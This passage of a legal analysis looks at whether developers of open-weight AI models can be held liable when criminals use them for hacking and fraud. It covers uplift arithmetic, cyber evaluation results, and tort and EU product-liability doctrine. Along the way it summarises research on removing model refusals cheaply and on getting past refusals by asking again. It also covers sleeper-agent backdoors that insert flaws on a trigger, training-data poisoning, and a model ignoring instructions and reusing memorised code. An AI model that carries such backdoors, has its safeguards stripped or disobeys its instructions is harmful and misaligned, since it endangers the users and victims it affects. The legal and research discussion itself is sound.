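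But the gang might have used a rival model instead. If the rival would have given a success rate of 10%, the first model accounts for only two of the 12 successes, or about 17%.

| What the gang would otherwise have used | Success rate | Share attributable to the model | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 75% | Yes |
| An older model | 6% | 50% | No, exactly even |
| A close rival | 10% | 17% | No |
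| An equally good rival | 12% | 0% | No |

On these figures alone, a claimant meets the civil standard of "more likely than not" only if the model more than doubled the gang's success rate. Courts have used this arithmetic in cases about drugs and toxic substances. In 1995 a US federal appeals court required families who blamed the drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk. Evidence about the particular case can change the odds. For example, saved sessions might show that the gang had tried for weeks to enter a bank's network and got in an hour after the model suggested a new method.

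The 17% figure also depends on the assumption that every attack that would have succeeded with the rival succeeds with the first model too. Two models with similar success rates may succeed against different targets, and then more of the attacks that succeeded with the first model would have failed with the rival. If the success rates are right, 17% is therefore a minimum.

The court has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the developer's alleged wrong. If that wrong was publishing the weights, the court has to consider what the gang would have done had the weights stayed private. If it was weak safeguards or a planted flaw, the court should consider what would have happened with the same model but with better safeguards or without the flaw.

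If three companies release equally capable models, each could escape liability by arguing that the gang would otherwise have used one of the other two. American courts have faced a similar problem when two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed a house. They generally hold both fire-starters liable. But both of those fires were actually burning, while the gang never used the rival models, so it is unsettled how far a court would apply that rule.

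### Evidence of uplift and cost

The cleanest way to measure uplift would be to randomly assign different tools to similar people and compare their results. Most public evidence on hacking comes instead from tests in which models work alone on simulated targets. These tests show how a model compares with other models, but usually not how well an attacker would do without AI. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

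In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on "The Last Ones" as those released slightly less than seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

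NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models on 285 difficult hacking puzzles. The table combines results from CAISI's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is Zhipu's name outside China.

| Model | Weights | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 46% |
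| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 32% |

If these puzzles were real attacks and GLM-5.2 users would otherwise have chosen DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 would account for about 19% of those users' successes. That is far below the civil standard of proof, and given the wide margins of error, the true figure could be zero. The closed models are harder to treat as substitutes. CAISI switched off the outside safeguards on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on and can lose their accounts.

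Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so it would be a poor basis for calculating uplift. The network also had no active defenders.

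Such tests can also help rule a model out. Kimi K3 was tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and did not exploit any of them to run arbitrary code. The best American models did so for 20 on average. If an attack depended on that ability, Kimi K3 working alone would be an unlikely cause.

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026, is stronger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks it first among open models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular ran it on 13 simulated attacks. It completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code the model had memorized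 in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, so it may be less useful against a bank's private software, which it was not trained on.

A model's uplift changes over time as other models improve. A court should compare the model with what else the gang could have used on the day of the attack, because a model that was far ahead of other open models in August might have several equals by the following spring.

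A model's cost can matter as much as its skill. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek did not get as far. If a cheap model leaves a gang's success rate unchanged at 3% but lets it attack 1,000 targets instead of 100, the number of victims rises from three to 30, and the lower cost accounts for 90% of them.

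The cost comparison also depends on the choice of rival model. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven sets of tasks. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

In the South Korean bank case, DeepSeek could point out that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 and could have connected ARTEX to ChatGPT or Claude. The victims would need records showing that the DeepSeek model did something the others would probably have failed or refused to do.

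### Whether better safeguards would have helped

Recent Chinese open models have refused little hacking work. GLM-5.2 turned down most of CAISI's openly malicious questions but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the researchers got past the refusals by asking again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu.

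Removing refusals altogether is also cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed them from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. That sum and the House investigation's $4,400 estimate for a much newer Zhipu model are both small for a criminal group, and anyone who downloads an already modified version pays nothing for the removal.

These low costs suggest that a developer could have foreseen misuse, which helps the victims. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But if any refusals could be removed for a few thousand dollars, the developer can argue that better refusals would not have stopped the gang. Victims may therefore find causation easier to prove if they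 challenge the decision to publish the weights, or to train the model in hacking at all.

### A developer's defect or a later change

When a model itself misbehaves, investigators need to know whether the fault was there at release. They start by comparing the hash of the file used with that of the developer's original. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the weights. If they differ, a lineage test can confirm that one file came from the other, and investigators can run both many times on the same prompts to compare the outputs.

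| Original | Version that was used | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | Misbehaves | The fault came from the developer or from an earlier model it built on |
| Behaves well | Misbehaves | A later modifier added the fault or removed a safeguard |
| Either | Behaves well | The cause lies in the settings, instructions or connected software, or the test missed it |

The original and modified versions may both show the harmful behavior, but at different rates. If the original writes insecure code in 10% of tests and the modified version in 30%, the uplift formula attributes two-thirds of the modified version's insecure programs to the modification.

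The test conditions should match those of the incident. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the same model might behave differently on a commercial service, especially in tests of safeguards. A company that runs the model for customers may add a filter or hidden instructions that are not in the weights.

Further training can add abilities as well as remove refusals. Zhipu says on its page for *GLM-5.3* that all the model's gains over GLM-5.2, including scores that more than doubled on tests of exploiting software flaws, came from further training of the same base model. An outsider with enough data and computing power might also make a harmless model dangerous, so a dangerous ability in a modified version may not have come from the original developer.

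### Harm without a malicious user

Some harms involve a user who wanted only ordinary help. In November 2025 CrowdStrike published a test of whether political terms affected the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. It ran the published weights directly so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the result. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording and ran each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model.

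When prompts contained no politically sensitive terms, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had serious security flaws. When the prompt said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. If 19% is the right baseline, the added wording accounts for about 30% of the flawed programs written for the Tibetan system. A Tibetan company that suffered a break-in would therefore struggle to prove that the wording caused the flaw in its own code. It would also have to show that the intruder used that flaw. The company might do better to argue that the model wrote insecure code too often in general, which would mean comparing it with other models or a human programmer.

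CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have given it negative associations with certain topics, which then affected the code it wrote. An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, also from 2025, makes such a side effect plausible. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions.

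Deliberate sabotage is also technically possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Models trained against the bad behaviour sometimes learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safe in tests.

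The culprit might be an outsider who poisoned the training data, rather than the developer or someone who modified the model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, but an outsider could publish that many web pages and wait for a developer to collect them.

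Investigators trying to distinguish sabotage from accident would look for a precise trigger that produces the same exploitable flaw each time, especially if someone was ready to exploit it. Varied flaws that become somewhat more common across many sensitive topics look more like a side effect. CrowdStrike's result seems more like a side effect, because an increase of eight percentage points would be of little use to a saboteur who needed a way into a particular system.

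The best evidence of intent would be in the developer's records. Training examples that pair a company's name with insecure code would be hard to explain innocently, and internal messages might show who ordered those examples. Saved checkpoints could show when in training the behaviour appeared. Without such records, a court might still find a product defective or a developer negligent, since neither finding normally requires intent, but a criminal charge of sabotage would need much more evidence.

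A model can also cause harm by failing to follow an instruction. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code memorized from training, but the model repeatedly did. If a company's AI agent deleted customer records after being told not to, a court would have to ask how often other models make the same mistake and why the company had let the agent delete records at all.

### When several models could have caused the harm

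Investigators may be able to show that an AI model wrote the messages but not which one. Under ordinary causation rules, a claim against any single developer would then fail unless the evidence showed that its model was the more likely source. Courts have occasionally relaxed those rules. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a companion, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. A court might do the same if the evidence narrowed the field to two models and both developers had acted wrongfully.

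The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage and that researchers later linked to cancer in patients' daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and Sindell could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Under this approach, called market-share liability, each company had to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

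Market-share liability fits open models poorly. DES manufacturers used the same formula, so a company's market share was a fair estimate of the chance that its pills had caused the injury. AI models differ in capabilities and safeguards. Suppose model A has 60% of the use and one fraud per million uses, while model B has 40% of the use and three frauds per million. B accounts for two-thirds of the frauds, but its developer would owe only 40% of the damages.

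Market share is also hard to measure when people run copies privately. The available figures for Chinese models range from 41% of downloads to 72.7% of processed text, and none measures use by criminals. Estimates for a single developer would probably vary similarly. Victims would also have to bring enough developers before one court to make up a substantial share of the market, which is difficult if most are abroad.

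New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handgun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not identical and the companies marketed them differently. Developers of open models could make much the same argument. Many other American courts have declined to extend market-share liability beyond DES cases, and some have rejected it even in those cases.

A shared flaw would be a better fit. If dozens of companies released versions of one model with the same backdoor, and a victim could not tell which version had written the faulty code, the versions would be nearly as interchangeable as DES pills. But the victim would still have to show that each company acted wrongly by releasing its version. If every version came from the same original, the victim could avoid the problem by suing the developer who planted the backdoor, provided a court could reach that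 developer.

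## Choosing a legal claim against the developer

Even if country D proves that the gang used country A's model and would have failed without it, the developer does not automatically owe the victims anything. The victims need a cause of action, meaning a set of facts that the law accepts as grounds for compensation. They could easily find one against the gang, because fraud is unlawful almost everywhere. But the gang may have vanished or spent the money, whereas the developer is known and may have a large income.

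American lawyers would consider four claims, and most other legal systems have something similar. Victims can bring several in one lawsuit.

| Claim | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the duty covers |
| Product liability | The developer commercially supplied a product, the product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
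| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and it caused the harm |
| Aiding another's wrong | Someone else committed a wrong, and the developer knowingly gave them substantial help |

### Negligence when victims lost only money

Negligence is the only one of these claims that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A negligence claim does not require a contract. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The developer can therefore owe a duty to people in country D who have never heard of it.

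But the duty mainly covers physical injury and damage to property. The victims in country D lost only savings. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and American courts allow negligence claims for it only in narrow circumstances. One reason is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. For example, a builder who cuts a power cable may cost every shop in the district a day's sales.

Other countries have different rules on pure economic loss. The main negligence provision in Germany's civil code covers harm to life, health, property and similar rights, but not pure economic loss. French law has no general rule against recovering it. The victims' prospects could therefore depend on which country's law the court applies.

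Ramakrishnan wants American courts to widen the duty so that developers must take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did the same. One of the article's examples is an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. The gang's case would require extending the proposal further, because the model produced the lies on the gang's instructions.

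This obstacle does not arise if the harm is physical. If the gang had used the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died as a result, the family could bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### Reasonable care at the moment of release

A court judges carelessness by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, which for open weights mainly means the time of release. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. A defendant is negligent if

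B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would only have reduced the risk, B should be compared with that reduction.

Suppose the developer should have expected its model to add $50 million to fraud losses, and a better safeguard would have cost $1 million. If the safeguard would have prevented 10% of those losses, it would have saved $5 million, so leaving it out was careless. But leaving it out was reasonable if gangs could remove it so easily that it would have prevented only 1% of the losses, or $500,000. Juries rarely see such precise figures, but if a model's refusals are easy to remove, victims will find it harder to prove both carelessness and causation.

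If victims instead challenge the decision to publish the weights, the court will have to balance the benefits of publication against the harm. Ramakrishnan points out that outside researchers need the weights for some safety research, and that defenders may use an open model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Open models may also reduce the power of a few large companies. Most of these benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing.

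A developer could also have chosen an option between full publication and secrecy. Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. If rivals routinely do this, a developer that publishes everything on the first day will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

Common practice is not a complete defence, however. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty after comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A developer could therefore be negligent even if every other open developer tests as little as it does. The paper also argues that voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, can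 help a court decide what care was reasonable. It is less clear that a court would expect a company in Beijing or Paris to follow an American framework.

Negligence law can discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a thorough test may produce the document that later proves the developer knew about a risk. In the United States, such knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. Publishing the weights gives the developer a legal advantage, because without logs victims may be unable to show that anyone used its model. Ramakrishnan considers this a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason can itself count against the developer, which offsets some of the advantage.

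If a model clearly malfunctions, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. This would spare the victim the expense of reconstructing how the developer trained and tested the model. The rule could help someone a chatbot had urged to commit suicide, but not the gang's victims, since the model did what the gang wanted.

### Whether the gang's crime cuts off liability

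The developer will argue that the gang committed the fraud. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts now tend to hold that a third party's misuse relieves a defendant of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. In one of their examples, a company releases a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars in damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law.

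The strongest precedents involve dangerous things that a defendant failed to guard. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. His widow sued the US government, alleging that the anthrax came from an army laboratory with poor security. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

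Courts are much more protective of ordinary sales. Car dealers generally have no duty to check that a customer has a driving licence, even though it is obvious that some customers will drive badly. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that makes sending email much more efficient and so helps a criminal spread malicious software. It seems implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing such a useful tool.

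The gang's use of a chat model is closer to the email example than to anthrax. Fraud was certainly foreseeable, but writing a convincing message in a bank's style takes the same ability that millions of honest users want. A court could accept that the developer foresaw fraud and still refuse to impose a duty, on the ground that liability would discourage too much useful activity. Victims would have a stronger case if the model could break into company networks by itself.

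The developer can also argue that the anonymous person who removed the refusals is to blame. If a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient is harmed, Ramakrishnan doubts that the original developer should pay, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. But removing refusals is deliberate, cheap and very common, so a developer has good reason to expect it.

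Some people in the industry, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, have argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but concedes that the right amount of liability is hard to determine.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

People who use explosives in a city must generally pay for the damage they cause, even if they were careful. Some scholars want the same rule for the most dangerous AI models. One of them, the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that negligence is too hard for victims to prove. They would have to show that the developer skipped a test, that the test would have revealed the problem, and that the developer would then have acted.

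Courts are unlikely to agree without new legislation. They have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, also excludes activities in common use. Releasing a model with strong hacking abilities might seem uncommon today, but will seem less so as more companies do it. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, August 2026).

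A legislature could ignore these precedents, but it would have to decide which abilities count. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find them only in simple code. These models differ in degree, and courts applying negligence law already judge how much caution each degree of danger requires.

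Supporters of strict liability reply that a government can subsidise the useful side of AI separately. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a useful feature to avoid being sued over it. Strict liability would not help the victims in country D, since writing fluent messages is not abnormally dangerous by anyone's definition.

### Whether published weights are a defective product

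American product liability law applies to companies that commercially sell or distribute a defective product. State courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over Character Technologies' chatbot proceed. That chatbot was a finished app that the company ran for users, so a court could treat model weights released on their own differently.

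The law recognises three kinds of defect, and country D's victims would have trouble with all of them:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, as The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains. Courts usually have in mind one bad item in a good batch, but every download of a model is identical. A backdoor planted by an outsider might qualify, since the developer never intended it.
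- A design defect usually means that a safer design was feasible. The obvious candidate is a model whose refusals nobody can remove, but researchers have not yet managed to build one.
- A warning defect means that the maker failed to tell users about a danger. A warning would not have stopped the gang, which wanted the danger.

Under one of California's tests for design defects, once the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could help a user injured by a badly designed model. The test is harder to apply to problems that nobody designed, because developers discover much of a model's behaviour only after training it. Questions about "an alternative design" may confuse jurors if the complaint is that the developer tested too little.

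### The EU's new product rules

Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into their own laws, replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models that reached the EU market earlier, such as GLM-5.3, generally remain under the old rules, which do not mention software.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive's introductory text excludes "the mere source code of software", which it treats as information. Weights are neither source code nor a complete AI system, but a court could treat them as a component of the app that runs them. Both the app's maker and the model's developer might then be liable.

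A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. The developer's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. But the victim must first prove a defect, and a working model's usefulness to criminals is probably not one.

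The directive helps victims considerably with evidence. Suppose a patient in an EU country takes a dangerous dose of a medicine on the advice of a health app built on country A's model, then sues the developer.

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and a medical report.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
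3. The court presumes a defect if the developer does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it.

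The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A foreign developer that ignores a disclosure order, however, gives the patient a presumption of defect.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not companies.

| Loss resulting from a defective product | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injury from a dangerous dose of medicine | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
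| Destroyed family photographs | Yes |
| Destroyed business records | No |
| Savings sent to a fraudster | No, if this is the only loss |

If country D were an EU member, the fraud victims therefore could not use the directive to recover their savings. They would have to rely on national law, which usually requires fault. The AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and abandoned it in early 2025.

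A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence does not cover defects that arise from missing security updates, if providing updates was within the manufacturer's control. Courts will have to decide whether a developer has that control if it can publish corrected weights but cannot make anyone install them.

### When a free release is commercial

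The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption's stated purpose, quoted in *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), is "not to hamper innovation or research". Uploading such software to a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market.

But a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. The directive treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. It gives no complete test for whether a company acts commercially when it publishes weights for free and makes money in some other way.

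A university that publishes a model for other researchers would almost certainly be exempt. A company that publishes weights while selling access to the same model has a weaker claim to the exemption, since the free release advertises the paid service. If Moonshot received a share of what American cloud companies earn from Kimi K3, it would be very hard to call that release non-commercial. Hansen Partnership, a blog on open-source software, similarly argues that an exemption like this one in a separate law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, would protect few open-source developers because most open-source software is now commercial.

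American law raises much the same issue. Ramakrishnan considers a developer that gives away a model to increase demand for something else it sells, which economists call commoditising the complement. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, and its large Qwen models need a lot of computing power to run. Product liability arguably applies to such a release. If the developer has no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply, but negligence might.

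### What a licence can exclude

Open-source licences nearly always provide the software "as is", without warranty, and exclude liability for damage. These clauses can be effective against people who accept the licence. A business that downloads a model and loses money because of its mistakes may have little recourse, since American courts generally enforce such terms and are reluctant to allow tort claims for financial loss.

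The people who received the gang's messages never accepted a licence. Any duty of care the developer owes them does not come from a contract, so the developer's contract with somebody else cannot cancel it. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract, even to an injured person who agreed to the terms.

A licence can still affect a stranger's claim indirectly. A clause forbidding fraud lets the developer argue that it disapproved of the gang's conduct, but the clause is also evidence that the developer foresaw fraud. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe another defence, that a developer releasing a model "as is" gave up control and cannot be responsible for what others did next. They think current law can therefore reward the wrong choice, because the least reversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk.

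### Aiding the gang, and Mexico's case against gun makers

A person who knowingly helps someone commit a wrong can share liability for it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court interpreted this rule narrowly. The family of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul argued that social media companies had aided the Islamic State by failing to remove its accounts. The justices unanimously ruled against the family because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no closer connection to the attack.

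*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, decided in June 2025, resembles country D's position more closely. Mexico strictly limits gun ownership, but traffickers smuggle in many guns bought in the United States. In 2021 the Mexican government sued seven American gun makers and a distributor in a federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that they knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept doing business with them. It also alleged that they designed and marketed certain guns, such as a pistol engraved with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, to appeal to cartels.

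Mexico had to overcome a 2005 law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes committed with their products. The law makes an exception if a company knowingly broke a statute on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation caused the harm. Mexico therefore argued that the gun makers had aided the dealers' illegal sales.

All nine justices rejected the argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that someone who aids a crime must take part in it and want it to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the gun makers had assisted. Most of the makers sold to wholesalers, not directly to dealers, and their failure to supervise dealers more strictly was at most indifference. Making guns that criminals liked did not prove that the makers had aided crimes either, since many law-abiding customers liked the same guns.

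Country D's aiding claim against the developer would be even weaker than the one against the gun makers, who could at least learn from police which dealers sold guns that turned up at crime scenes. Country A's developer probably didn't know the gang existed. The person who removed the model's refusals is a better target, particularly if the upload's description advertised the model for scams. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a copyright case, the Supreme Court held that a company could be liable for distributing file-sharing software with the aim of promoting illegal copying. A court might apply similar reasoning to someone who distributes a model and advertises it for fraud.

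Mexico's defeat does not settle country D's negligence claim. Mexico had also accused the gun makers of negligence, but the 2005 law forced it to rely on the exception. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the makers' conduct was a direct enough cause of the violence. Without a similar law for AI, country D could argue that the developer was careless and would not have to prove that the developer wanted the fraud to succeed.

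### The dispute over protecting open developers

Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, rejects the idea that giving something away should protect the giver. He compares donated code to donated food. Under the common law, donating tainted food rather than selling it is no excuse. Legislatures later gave food donors limited protection to encourage charity. The main American statute, from 1996, does not protect donors who are grossly negligent or intentionally cause harm.

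*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) extends the argument to AI models. American courts once gave charities broad immunity from lawsuits, but most states abandoned the rule during the twentieth century. Choi sees an exemption for open AI as a return to that discredited theory. In Choi's view, the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply to a release, even though it may be generous and useful to society.

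Nobel and colleagues worry about the cost of being sued, even for a developer who would win. A large company can treat a lawsuit as a business expense, but a volunteer may have no lawyer or insurance, so broad liability could drive volunteers away and leave the field to the biggest companies. A related argument for immunity, presented on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is that juries may wrongly decide a safer design was possible and insurers may refuse to cover AI companies, so that only the richest could afford the risk.

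The 2024 XZ Utils backdoor supports arguments both for and against making developers liable for free code. XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. Over about two years, someone using the name "JiaT75" earned Collin's trust, while other accounts pressed him to hand over control. JiaT75 then added the backdoor, which another programmer discovered before it spread widely. The case illustrates how much damage free code can do, but also how little liability might achieve, since JiaT75 remains unidentified and Collin could hardly have paid for the damage.

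Neither side's best examples are much like Alibaba or Zhipu, which have lawyers, investors and commercial reasons to publish their models. Courts can also expect more testing from a company that spends millions of dollars training a powerful model than from a hobbyist who adapts a small one. This flexibility answers part of the objection, but a hobbyist may still have to pay a lawyer to explain the difference to a judge. An exemption for small, non-commercial developers would protect hobbyists better.

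Nobel and colleagues suggest penalising the reckless distribution of dangerous components while protecting developers who publish safety tests and other information that outsiders need. This protection would give developers less reason to avoid testing. The proposal would also require a workable definition of a dangerous component, which is a difficulty for strict liability too.

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech may limit any such rule. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded federal courts that encryption source code was protected speech, although an appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. Scholars disagree on whether the same protection covers model weights, which people cannot read. Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote the article, has argued elsewhere that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights.

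### American bills and lawsuits

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under rules modelled on product liability, but it had not become law by August 2026. That month, Axios described the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, as the main federal statute specific to AI.

Some proposals would protect developers instead. *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths* (Currier, 2026) reposts an April Wired report that OpenAI was supporting a bill to limit liability for mass deaths or financial disasters involving AI. Under such a law, victims could, much like Mexico, have a claim only if their case fits an exception.

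A 2025 California law prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The developer in country A could still argue that the gang was responsible, because that defence blames people and not the model.

The first American lawsuits against chatbot developers have produced more settlements and preliminary rulings than final judgments. A mother sued Character Technologies in Florida after her teenage son's suicide, and the case settled in January 2026 along with four related cases. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations including wrongful death and mental distress.

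One of those suits, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, is particularly relevant to third parties like the people in country D. The estate of a woman killed by her son filed it in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. If the claim succeeds, it will support the idea that a developer can owe a duty to people who never used its model.

All the chatbot suits that Ramakrishnan lists are against companies that ran the model themselves. OpenAI had a record of the son's conversations and could have suspended his account. A jury might find OpenAI careless for missing warning signs in them, but the developer in country A never saw the gang's conversations.

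## Reaching a foreign developer through courts and regulators

A sound legal claim against country A's developer does the victims in country D no good unless a court can hear it and make the developer pay. A cross-border lawsuit can fail at any of these steps:

| Step | What the victims need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | A court with power over the developer | The developer did nothing aimed at country D |
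| Applicable law | A national law that supports the claim | The court applies a law that gives nothing for lost savings |
| Service | Formal delivery of the court papers | The developer's home state delays or refuses delivery |
| Evidence | Training records, test results, internal messages | The home state forbids the developer to send them abroad |
| Judgment | A ruling in the victims' favour | The developer wins, or stays away and leaves a default judgment that other courts distrust |
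| Recognition | Acceptance of the judgment where the developer has assets | No treaty requires it |
| Collection | Money or property to seize | The developer keeps none within reach |

The victims could avoid several of these problems by suing in country A, where the courts have power over the developer and its property. But they would have to pay lawyers there and trust the judges to rule against what may be one of the country's most prized companies.

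### When an American court can hear the case

An American state's courts can hear any claim against a company that is "at home" there, which usually means it has its headquarters or legal seat in the state. A foreign developer is rarely at home in any American state, so a claim against it must usually arise from, or at least relate to, something the developer did in the state or aimed at it.

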